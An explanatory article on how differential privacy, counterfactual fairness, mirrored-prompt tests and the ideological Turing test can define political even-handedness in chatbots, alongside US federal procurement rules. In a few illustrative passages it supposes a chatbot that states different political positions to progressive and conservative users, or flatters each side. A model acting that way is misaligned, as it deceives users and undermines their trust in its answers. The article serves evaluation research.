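# Indistinguishability Definitions of AI Even-Handedness: Differential Privacy, Counterfactual Fairness and the Ideological Turing Test

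## What an indistinguishability definition of neutrality says

An indistinguishability definition specifies political neutrality in an AI system by a test, whereas people usually describe it by what the system should avoid, such as taking sides or helping one camp more than the other. Someone collects two sets of answers that should be alike in some respect, such as a chatbot's answers to progressives and to conservatives, and gives them to an observer without saying which is which. If the observer cannot tell the sets apart, the chatbot is neutral in that respect. Cryptographers developed this kind of definition in the 1980s to state exactly what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing. Differential privacy, which protects individuals in a data set, has the same form. Closely related definitions appear in counterfactual fairness, a standard for decisions about people, and in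 the ideological Turing test, which checks whether someone can state an opponent's view convincingly.

Most political use of chatbots is mundane. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). A slant in answers to ordinary political questions would be harder to spot than an endorsement.

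Developers already publish figures for even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave six models scores between 66% and 97%. By October 2026 the company was reporting 99% for three newer Claude models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site. OpenAI has its own bias evaluation, and in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) it commits to keeping ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral".

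Other tests have produced different results. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put researchers' questions on hot-button issues to several models. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini offered both left and right positions in more than 90% of its answers. In Anthropic's test seven months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. The two tests may have covered different model versions, since these change quickly, but they also measured different things. Anthropic mostly compared the help a model gives with opposing requests. Schaul looked at the default answer, which is what a model says to an open question that doesn't ask it to take or describe a side. A model can write a good essay for either side on request and still volunteer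 only one side's arguments. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

### The US neutrality requirement

Since July 2025 the US government has also required neutrality in the large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) that it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, allows agencies to buy only models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and candour about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of dogmas, and the only example the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers,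 unless those judgments are "prompted by" the user or the user can easily see them. The order sets no test or threshold. Under the order, the White House budget office must let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation.

The budget office's guidance came on December 11, 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. At a minimum an agency must request four things from the vendor:

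- an acceptable use policy
- a summary card for the model, system or data
- user guides
- a channel for complaints about outputs

An agency that wants more assurance may request the vendor's own bias evaluations and the method behind them. Vought's example of a method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". This is the closest the federal documents come to a definition, and they set no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

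Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the guidance on to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, drafted a contract clause that used the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Large technology firms objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers. The government may run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in a model's output. The clause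 took effect on October 19, 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

A day later, the Pentagon moved the other way. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's director for contracting policy, reminded acquisition leaders that compliance with the order and the guidance is mandatory and gave them template language for enforcing the principles. So the requirement stands in late 2026, but the order gives vendors no measure of whether a particular model meets it, and the guidance gives them no number to check against.

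### Why the definition compares answers

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes maximum equal approval, under which people on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their view. The paper also explains why simpler definitions, based on what an answer contains or what it does to the reader, fail. A chatbot trained to have no effect on anyone's political beliefs would work to stop people changing their minds, and it might hide a good argument or lie to do so. Requiring truth is not enough either, since a writer can mislead with true facts by leaving others out. "Objectivity" has the problem that somebody has to decide which facts matter most.

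Indistinguishability definitions also don't require an evaluator to judge the content of an answer. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot describes a higher minimum wage differently to different people without deciding whether it is good policy. The drawback is that a bad answer passes if everyone gets the same one.

### The judge and the advantage

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. One mentions being a progressive and the other mentions being a conservative, but their wording is otherwise identical. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, each person asks many times, which produces two piles of answers. Someone flips a fair coin to choose a pile, draws one answer from it and shows it to a judge, who guesses which of the two people received it. The judge, called a "distinguisher" in the technical literature,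 can be a person, a program or a statistical test.

The judge's advantage measures how much better than chance the guesses are:

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{guess "conservative"} \mid \text{conservative asked}] - \Pr[\text{guess "conservative"} \mid \text{progressive asked}]$$

An advantage of 0 means the guesses carry no information, and an advantage of 1 means the judge is never wrong. With a fair coin, the share of correct guesses is one half plus half the advantage.

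Suppose 60% of the answers to the conservative and 40% of the answers to the progressive mention job losses first. A judge who guesses "conservative" whenever job losses come first has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and is right 60% of the time. If both sets of answers are about the same length, a judge who only counts words has an advantage of 0 and would find the same chatbot neutral. The advantage therefore depends on the judge. The strictest definitions limit the advantage of every possible judge, while practical tests measure it for only one or two.

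The judge's advantage also depends on how many answers the judge sees. If the first judge sees 25 independent answers from the same pile and goes with the majority of the 25 guesses, the share of correct decisions rises from 60% to about 85%, an advantage of roughly 0.69. Someone who reads many answers in the logs can therefore detect a tilt that is too slight to notice in a single answer.

### Four blanks

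A definition of this kind has to specify four things: what varies between the two conditions, what the judge compares, who the judge is, and how close is close enough. The four definitions used in the rest of the comparison specify them as follows.

| Definition | What varies | What the judge compares | Who judges | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One person's data | The probability of each possible output | Any judge at all, with any outside knowledge | Within a factor set by a number, epsilon (ε) |
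| Counterfactual fairness | A person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, inside a causal model | The probability of each decision about that person | A calculation within the causal model | Identical |
| Mirrored requests | The side that the user wants help with | The quality of the help | A human or model grader with a scoring guide | Equal scores, within a margin the tester picks |
| Ideological Turing test | Whether the author holds the view | Accounts of the view | People who hold it | Judges do no better than chance |

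The definitions in the first two rows are mathematical, while the last two depend on someone's reading of a text, so their results can change with the reader.

Filling in the blanks also quickly shows what a loose statement of neutrality leaves open. One of the character traits on which Anthropic has trained Claude is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This has the form of an indistinguishability definition, with an unspecified "someone" as the judge. But that judge is guessing the chatbot's politics, whereas the judge in the minimum-wage case was guessing the asker's. The trait also does not specify how often the guess may succeed. A chatbot that agreed with every asker could be very hard to place politically on average, though anyone who saw a single conversation would place it at once.

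### Asker invariance and mirror symmetry

The term "even-handedness" is used for two requirements that people often confuse. The first, asker invariance, means that the answer to a fixed question does not depend on the asker's politics. A progressive and a conservative who ask about a $15 minimum wage should get answers drawn from the same distribution. The wording may still differ because the model's output varies from run to run, but no judge should be able to tell from the differences who asked.

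Mirror symmetry concerns opposite requests. Suppose one user asks for the best case for raising the minimum wage, and another asks for the best case against. The two essays should be equally good but should differ in content. A judge can immediately tell which one argues for the rise, so the advantage is 1 even if the model is even-handed. A useful test has to remove the side from the comparison, usually by scoring each essay on qualities such as depth and evidence and comparing only the scores. Most of the difficulty is in this step, because whoever writes the scoring guide decides what counts as a good argument about wages.

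Neither asker invariance nor mirror symmetry implies the other. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone, whatever their politics, that Congress should raise the minimum wage, and writes a detailed essay for the increase but a thin one against it. It satisfies asker invariance but not mirror symmetry. A second chatbot writes excellent essays on both sides but, when asked for its own view, tells progressives that it supports the increase and conservatives that it opposes it. This is ideological mimicry, a shift in the stated position toward the politics that the user signals, and it violates asker invariance even though the essays satisfy mirror symmetry.

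In practice the two requirements get mixed because a request reveals something about the person making it. Somebody who wants a persuasive essay for a higher minimum wage probably favours one, so a tester who varies the request also partly varies the apparent asker. Anthropic built its prompt set to include both arguments for and against political positions and the ways users of different leanings might ask for help. A single score from such a set cannot show which requirement a model failed.

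The wording of the executive order is ambiguous in the same way. If a user requests an essay arguing for a rise in the wage, the judgment in it is plainly "prompted by" that user, so a vendor may supply it. It is less clear whether a progressive who mentions their politics and then asks if the wage should go up has prompted the chatbot to endorse the rise. A vendor could argue that they have, although telling each camp what it already believes is hard to reconcile with being a "nonpartisan" tool. The prompt pairs in Vought's guidance do not settle the question, because a tester can build a pair either by changing the asker and keeping the question or by keeping the asker and reversing the request.

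## Hiding the asker's politics with the privacy bound

Asker invariance resembles a much older problem in official statistics. A census office wants to publish facts about a population without revealing anyone's data, but nearly every figure depends a little on each person. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced an inequality that precisely limits how much an output may depend on one person's data. The same inequality can limit how much a chatbot's answer depends on the asker's politics, and therefore how much anyone can learn about those politics from the answer.

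### The original bound

In their setting, a trusted server holds a database with one row per person. An analyst sends questions, and the server replies with the true answer plus random noise. Take any two databases, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in only one row. The server's method $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every possible output $y$,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

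For small ε, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is close to $1+\varepsilon$, so ε = 0.1 lets any output be up to about 10% more likely with one version of the row than with the other. In the simplest case, the analyst asks for a count, such as how many people in the database smoke. One person can change the answer by at most 1, so adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε satisfies the bound. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. This error hardly matters in a survey of 100,000 people, but it hides whether any one of them smokes.

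Most definitions in cryptography limit a judge's advantage, which is the difference between two probabilities. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues limited the ratio of the probabilities instead, because a small average difference can hide a serious leak. Suppose the server picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's whole row. Changing one row alters the output only if the server picks that row, so no judge's advantage exceeds $1/n$, but every output exposes somebody. The server fails any limit on the ratio, because the published row would have had probability zero if that person's data had been different.

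Many applications use a looser version with a second number, δ, which allows a small probability of exceeding the ratio. For every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta$$

The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) states this condition for single outputs, but for text it has to cover sets of outputs. Any exact 300-word answer is so improbable that its probability would be less than δ, so every chatbot would pass a test on single outputs.

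### From a database row to the asker

Local differential privacy needs no trusted server. Each person's data is randomised before anyone else sees it, and the bound applies to any two values the data could take. The classic method is randomised response, which survey researchers use for embarrassing yes-or-no questions. The respondent gives the true answer with probability $p$ and the false one otherwise. As *Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with the Subsampled and Aggregated Randomized Response Mechanism* (2022) notes, this is exactly ε-differentially private when $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At ε = 1, respondents tell the truth 73.1% of the time.

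A chatbot user is like a database with one row. But if the bound protected the user's entire message, it would hide the question along with the politics, and a question about wage law would have to get nearly the same answers as one about pasta. Pufferfish, a generalisation of differential privacy, allows narrower secrets. The designer lists the pairs of facts that outputs must not distinguish and describes how the rest of the data might be distributed. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, used it to protect attributes such as race and gender. If the secret is the asker's politics, the requirement is that for every question $q$ and every set $S$ of answers,

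$$\Pr[\text{answer}\in S \mid q,\ \text{progressive}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{answer}\in S \mid q,\ \text{conservative}]+\delta$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this is asker invariance. Developers can also apply differential privacy to training data, to limit how much any one source shapes the model, but here the protected fact is something the finished model learns about its user.

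The bound applies to each question separately, so it doesn't limit what the choice of question reveals. Suppose 90% of progressives' questions are about student debt and 10% about property tax, the shares are reversed for conservatives, and the chatbot answers each question the same way for everyone. Then ε is 0 for each question, but someone who reads the pooled logs can still guess the asker's side 90% of the time from the topic alone, and the pooled ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. Foulds and colleagues address the same problem in university admissions, where different groups may apply to different departments, by using their bound within each department. They also state a theorem that the bound then holds for the whole university, but the student-debt example shows that this can fail when the groups apply to departments in different proportions.

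The bound covers only what the answer adds to what a judge already knows. A judge who sees the question can often tell the asker's politics from its wording. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues discuss a parallel case in which a database shows that smoking is linked to heart disease. Anyone who knows that a certain person smokes will then raise their estimate of that person's risk. The researchers don't count this as a breach of privacy, because the inference doesn't depend on that person's row in the database.

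### How often a judge can be right

By Bayes' rule, a judge who sees an answer should multiply the odds by the ratio of that answer's probabilities under the two conditions. The bound keeps this ratio at or below $e^{\varepsilon}$. If half the askers are conservative and half progressive, the odds start at 1 to 1 and can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, so the judge is right at most this share of the time:

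$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

| ε | Largest ratio | Judge right at most | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.41 | 1.50 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 0.76 |

Randomised response reaches this ceiling, since a judge who takes every reply at face value is right with probability $p$. The judge in the minimum-wage example, who looked only at whether job losses came first, also reaches it. The ratio there was 60% to 40%, or 1.5, so ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the ceiling equals the judge's success rate.

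When the odds start uneven, the bound limits how far they can move. A judge who is already 90% sure the asker is conservative, perhaps because of the question, can become at most 90.9% sure at ε = 0.1.

Statisticians describe the same limit with two error rates. Let α be the share of progressives whom the judge calls conservative, and β the share of conservatives whom the judge calls progressive. Under ε-differential privacy, every judge's errors satisfy

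$$\alpha + e^{\varepsilon}\beta \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \beta \ge 1$$

At ε = 0.1, a judge who mislabels 5% of progressives as conservatives can correctly identify at most 5.5% of conservatives. According to *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014), a method is differentially private if and only if the error rates of every test stay within the limits set by ε. Limiting ε is therefore the same as limiting how well any judge can do, including judges no tester has thought of.

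### Long conversations

If a judge reads a whole conversation and each turn satisfies the bound given everything that came before it, the ratios multiply and the values of ε add up. Twenty turns at 0.1 allow a total of 2, so the judge could be right up to 88% of the time. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe ε as a "privacy budget" that a series of questions uses up, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, as chatbot users do. To keep a twenty-turn conversation to a total of 0.1, a developer would have to keep each turn to 0.005.

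The 88% is a worst case, which the judge reaches only if all twenty answers lean in the same direction as far as the bound allows. Even with randomised response, the most revealing method that a per-turn bound permits, this happens in only about three conversations in a million. On average, the best judge is right about 59% of the time after twenty turns and about 69% after a hundred. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the exact limit for repeated use, which is tighter than the sum of the per-turn bounds. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that repeated randomised response behaves, apart from a small error, like a single private method whose ε grows with the square root of the number of turns.

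The judge who read 25 of the minimum-wage answers was right about 85% of the time, but the 25 values of ε add up to about 10, which would allow an accuracy of more than 99.99%. Because the sum covers even the unluckiest user, it can allow much higher accuracy than someone reading the logs would usually achieve.

The effect of the asker's politics also adds up within a single answer, because a language model writes text piece by piece. If their politics shift the probability of each word by at most 1%, the shifts over 300 words could still produce an ε of about 3.

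### Edits, labels and telltale words

Processing an answer after the chatbot has produced it cannot raise ε, as long as the later step has no separate access to the asker's politics. Fioretto and colleagues list this property, called post-processing immunity, among the most important properties of differential privacy. It covers translations, summaries and a grader's score of the answer. It does not cover a program that adjusts the tone to a stored profile of the user, because the profile adds new information.

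Post-processing also suggests a way to enforce the bound. A program could rewrite each message as a neutrally worded question and pass only the rewritten version to the model that answers. The answer could then reveal no more about the asker's politics than the rewritten question does. Deleting "I'm a conservative" would not be enough, since calling the estate tax a "death tax" can also hint at the asker's politics.

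When the bound is applied to text, one rare phrase can violate it. Suppose a chatbot opens one answer in 1,000 to conservatives with "As a fellow conservative" and never does so with progressives. The ratio for those answers is a positive number divided by zero, so no finite ε is large enough, even if everything else is identical and the best judge's advantage is only 0.001. A harmless phrase can have the same effect. If the chatbot repeats that the user mentioned being conservative, the answer completely reveals the user's politics. Language models assign some probability to every word, but many systems discard the least likely words before choosing one, which turns very small probabilities into zeros.

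Setting δ to 0.001 would make the example pass, but it would also permit a complete disclosure in one in every 1,000 conversations, or 10,000 for a service with 10 million political conversations.

Alternatively, a tester can sort the answers under coarse labels and compare how often each label occurs. Suppose 30% of the answers to progressives mostly favour a higher minimum wage, 20% mostly oppose it and 50% are balanced, while the figures for conservatives are 20%, 30% and 50%. Then ε is 0.41, though a real tester has to estimate such percentages from a limited sample. Because labelling is a form of post-processing, the ε for the labels cannot exceed the ε for the full text, but it can be much smaller. For example, a chatbot that condescends to one side would pass if the labels record only the position taken.

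### The same bound in fairness and neutrality research

Researchers had already taken this idea from privacy into decisions about people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, were concerned about companies such as an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a card company then used to decide which credit card to show them. Their principle was that similar people should get similar treatment:

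$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for person $x$, $D$ measures how easily a judge could tell two distributions apart, and $d$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If $D$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio, two people at distance 0.1 get outcomes that satisfy the privacy bound with ε = 0.1. Differential privacy is the special case in which databases take the place of people and the distance is ε times the number of rows that differ. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues also explain that a company can't achieve fairness by deleting a protected attribute from its records, because other data often encode the attribute redundantly, as a neighbourhood can encode race.

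In *Information Neutral Recommender System*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) tried to make recommendations that don't depend on one chosen viewpoint. They were motivated by an example from Eli Pariser, who popularised the term "filter bubble". Pariser had befriended mostly progressives on Facebook, and the site stopped suggesting conservatives. The proposed system would ignore whether a potential friend was conservative or progressive, but could still consider where that person came from. Training penalises mutual information, which measures how much the predicted ratings reveal about the variable chosen as the viewpoint. In a test on 9,409 film ratings, a heavier penalty made predictions less dependent on the user's gender, or on whether the film was newer than 1990, with little loss of accuracy.

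Only the gender test corresponds to asker invariance. Pariser's complaint was about the political mix of the suggestions, so addressing it is more like requiring a default answer to include both sides.

Kamishima and colleagues also explain why somebody has to choose a viewpoint. According to the "ugly duckling theorem", if every possible feature counts equally, any two things are equally similar, so an ugly duckling is as similar to an ordinary duckling as two ordinary ducklings are to each other. Recommending means sorting items into interesting and uninteresting ones, which requires some features to count for more than others. A recommender therefore can't be neutral toward every viewpoint at once. Similarly, a chatbot can ignore the asker's politics but not everything about the message.

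Kamishima then worked with Kazuto Fukuchi and Jun Sakuma on a definition that limits a ratio. η-neutrality dates from 2013, and the journal version is Fukuchi, Kamishima and Sakuma (2015), *Prediction with Model-Based Neutrality*. As Fukuchi (2018), in *Theoretical Analyses of Learning under Fairness*, states it, a probability distribution is η-neutral, for a given η ≥ 0, if every viewpoint $v$ and every prediction $y$ satisfy

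$$\frac{\Pr[v, y]}{\Pr[v]\,\Pr[y]} \le 1+\eta$$

The ratio is 1 when the prediction and the viewpoint are independent. If the two political sides are equally common, a judge who sees the prediction guesses the side correctly at most $(1+\eta)/2$ of the time, so η is an upper bound on the judge's advantage. An η of 0.05 corresponds to an ε of 0.1, and an η of 0.46 to an ε of 1.

η-neutrality can apply to users who haven't stated a viewpoint, because a separate model predicts it from their data. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound*, give the example of an article recommender that could infer from a user's reading history whether the user supports nuclear power. Neutrality would keep the recommendations from following that prediction. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts the viewpoint. If the model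 outputs the same value for everyone, every recommender counts as neutral, and Fukuchi calls such neutrality meaningless. η-neutrality also had no proof that it would hold for people outside the training data. Fukuchi and Sakuma proved a guarantee of this kind for a simpler measure, the gap between how often the recommendations and the predicted viewpoint agree and how often they disagree.

Foulds and colleagues introduced differential fairness, which starts from the "80% rule", a US guideline on employment discrimination. Under the rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group gets a favourable outcome at less than 80% of the rate of an advantaged group. They extend the comparison to every outcome and every pair of groups, and require each ratio of probabilities to lie between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. The 80% rule corresponds to an ε of 0.223.

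In their worked example, a company hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores average 10 in one group and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The company hires 31% of the lower-scoring group and 93% of the higher-scoring group, a ratio of about 3. It rejects 69% of the lower-scoring group and 6.7% of the other, a ratio of 10.35. ε is the natural log of the larger ratio, ln 10.35 = 2.337. If the groups are the same size, a judge who learns that the company rejected an applicant can be 91% sure that the applicant is from the lower-scoring group. Across all applicants, the judge's best guess is right 81% of the time.

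A bound on every combination of attributes guarantees the same bound for each attribute alone, but the reverse is not true. In a university admissions example, Foulds and colleagues calculate an ε of 0.233 for gender and 0.867 for race, but 1.511 for the two combined. A chatbot could likewise treat progressives and conservatives alike overall while treating older conservatives quite differently from younger ones. Checking every combination requires a lot of data, and *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) points out that there is often too little for small subgroups. It describes a looser definition that lets the unfairness exceed ε for a small part of the population.

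Foulds and colleagues also trained classifiers on census data to satisfy their definition. Training toward the 80% rule cut ε from 1.65 for a standard classifier to 0.38, while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.3%. They calculated these values of ε from the classifiers' predicted probabilities. When they counted yes-or-no decisions instead, ε fell only from 2.12 to 1.68. How large the improvement looked depended heavily on what they treated as the output, and a tester who chooses labels for a chatbot's answers makes the same choice.

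### The case for the privacy bound

The bound's main strength is that nobody has to list the possible biases in advance. A small ε limits differences in tone, in which facts are omitted, and in anything else a reader might notice, whereas a test of tone or a fact-check would each miss some of these. Foulds and colleagues prove that for any score that is never negative, such as the number of correct facts in an answer or a rating for courtesy, the average for one group's answers is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the average for the other's. At ε = 0.1, the higher average exceeds the lower by at most 10.5%.

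The bound also applies to each user's answers, not only to an average over users, and it limits how quickly small differences can build up over a long conversation. A score from single-turn prompts can hide a rare but blatant case, and it doesn't measure that buildup.

Privacy also costs a chatbot less than it costs a statistics office. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues show that a useful database has to leak something, because outputs that hardly depended on anyone's data would contain no usable statistics. A chatbot's account of what a $15 minimum wage would do doesn't need to depend on the asker's politics at all. The chatbot can reach ε = 0 on that question by ignoring them, without adding noise or making the answer worse. (It would also reach ε = 0 by giving everyone the same slanted answer.)

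A database server provably meets the privacy bound because it adds noise of a known size. A language model has no comparable step. Unless a developer builds something like the rewriting program, the bound can be used as a standard to test a chatbot but does not guarantee how it will behave.

### When the asker's politics should matter

Users sometimes need an answer that depends on their politics, such as when a voter asks which primary candidates share their positions or someone wants to read the best book by a political opponent. If ε were 0.1 for every request, the chatbot would have to suggest nearly the same candidates and books to everyone.

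The distance in *Fairness Through Awareness* can allow for this if each whole request, including the asker's politics, counts as an individual. Two requests that differ only in politics could be 0.1 apart if they ask what a higher minimum wage would do, and 5 apart if they ask which candidates share the user's views. At a distance of 5, an answer may be up to 148 times as likely for one asker as for the other, which is hardly a restriction. Whether the conservative's list of candidates is as good as the progressive's is then a question of mirror symmetry, which the privacy bound doesn't address.

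Distances also add up along a chain. If a request with no political cue is at distance 0.1 from both the progressive and the conservative version, the answers to those two versions can differ by an ε of at most 0.2. A tester who compares each side with an asker of unstated politics therefore also gets a limit on the difference between the sides.

Mixed requests are harder. If a conservative asks for an explanation of the minimum wage that other conservatives would find convincing, the examples should probably change while the facts stay the same. A single distance for the whole answer can't distinguish changes in the facts from changes in the examples. A tester could label the two separately and set a tight bound for the facts and a loose one for the examples.

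Whoever sets the distances decides which political differences are relevant. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also separated the trusted party that holds the data from the vendor that wants to classify people, but an AI developer is usually both. Fioretto and colleagues call the need for a problem-specific metric an "obvious drawback" of the approach, because such metrics may be hard to design.

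In one respect, a metric is probably easier to set for politics than for lending. A lender's metric has to compare people's ability to repay, which is itself disputed, whereas most people could agree on a distance near zero for two users who ask the same factual question in the same words. They would disagree about less clear cases. If a user mentions being a progressive and then asks whether the minimum wage should go up, whoever sets the metric has to choose a number for how much that mention may change the answer, a question the US executive order leaves open with the words "prompted by". A government could set the distances to favour one side, for instance by letting answers about climate vary with the asker but not answers about immigration. A developer could set them so large that a chatbot that flatters everyone would pass.

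A chatbot could also let users choose, ignoring their politics by default and taking them into account only when asked. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues imagined a menu of metrics, each protecting certain attributes, though they left open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. Letting users choose would work better for reading suggestions than for questions of fact, since a user who wanted to hear only their own side could switch the protection off.

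## Limiting the influence of any one source on the model

A chatbot that ignores the asker's politics can still give everyone the same slanted answer. The slant may come from a contributor to its training data, such as a publisher with a large archive, a donor who funds a data set, or a worker who rates the model's draft answers. The privacy bound can address this if the training data varies instead of the asker. The judge then compares two models, one trained on everything and one trained without a particular contributor's material. If no judge can tell their answers apart much better than chance, that contributor had almost no influence. The inequality is the same as for a database, with training as the method and each contributor's material as a row.

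### Clipping and noise

A model learns by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, which is the adjustment that would improve the model's prediction of that example. The program usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples and adjusts the model by that average, so one odd example with a huge gradient can have a large effect.

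*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) outlines the standard private training method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). DP-SGD shrinks, or "clips", any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise proportional to that length to the sum of the gradients. Clipping limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides whether that example was in the training data.

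An "example" here is usually a single document, so a newspaper with 1,000 articles counts as 1,000 contributors unless the developer groups the articles and clips their combined gradient.

The guarantee covers the finished model, so it also covers every answer the model gives, however many questions people ask. The bound on how much the asker's politics can affect the answers is weaker because its ε adds up over a conversation. But an agency that buys a model can't check the guarantee by asking the model questions, because the guarantee concerns what training would have produced from different data. The agency would have to inspect the training process.

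### What a single source can do

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the guarantee as a promise to each person that contributing data will not affect them. For neutrality, the useful promise is instead that no contributor can affect the model much. Suppose ε is 0.01 per contributor, and a model trained without a certain publisher would endorse a $15 minimum wage in 20% of its answers. With the publisher's archive included, the figure must lie between 19.8% and 20.2%. This holds whatever the archive contains, even text written to manipulate the model, and nobody has to read it or decide whether it is biased. The same limit would apply to a rater who always marked down conservative answers.

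The limit on influence does not apply to the developer, who chooses the sources and writes the instructions that all the raters follow. It also covers only the training stages that use differential privacy. Hansen and colleagues mostly started from models already trained on large public data sets without privacy protection, and used DP-SGD only for the final tuning, because this tends to reduce accuracy less than using it throughout. A chatbot developer who did the same could limit each rater's influence but not that of a publisher whose archive was in the earlier data.

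### A thousand contributors

The limit weakens quickly when contributors influence the model in the same direction. Removing one contributor changes the probability of an answer by a factor of at most $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01. Removing a second can change it by the same factor again, so removing 1,000 can change it by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) proves that ε for a group of $k$ contributors is $k$ times the individual ε.

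| Contributors | ε for the group | Largest ratio | Judge right at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

With 1,000 contributors, an answer that the model would otherwise give once in 22,000 conversations could become its answer nearly every time.

This is a worst case, but a realistic method can come close to it. Suppose a program counts the articles that oppose a higher minimum wage and adds noise with a typical size of 100, which gives an ε of 0.01 per article. The noise hides one extra article. But a thousand extra articles shift the count by ten times the typical noise, and a judge who knew the two possible true counts could pick the correct one 99.7% of the time. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves, for a more general form of the guarantee, that the bound for groups cannot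 in general be improved.

The looser version of the guarantee, which allows a small failure probability δ, weakens even more for groups. In Vadhan's formula, the failure probability for a group of $k$ contributors is $k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$. With an ε of 0.01 and the δ of 0.00001 that Hansen and colleagues use, this exceeds 1 at about 525 contributors, and larger groups have no guarantee.

The calculation is the same for a coordinated campaign as for a thousand strangers who happen to agree. A developer can't solve this by choosing a much smaller ε. If one political side supplies half of $n$ contributors, holding that side to a total of 0.1 requires an ε of $0.2/n$ for each contributor. But then the total for all $n$ contributors is only 0.2, so the probability of any answer would be within about 22% of its probability under a model trained on no data, which means the model has learned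 almost nothing. Vadhan notes that, in general, the definition stops being useful when ε is below $1/n$.

### Patterns that many sources share

Privacy researchers wanted analyses to reveal shared patterns, such as the link between smoking and disease. Dwork and Roth present this as a central aim of differential privacy, and *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) calls the consequences for individual smokers unavoidable, since any accurate analysis would have them.

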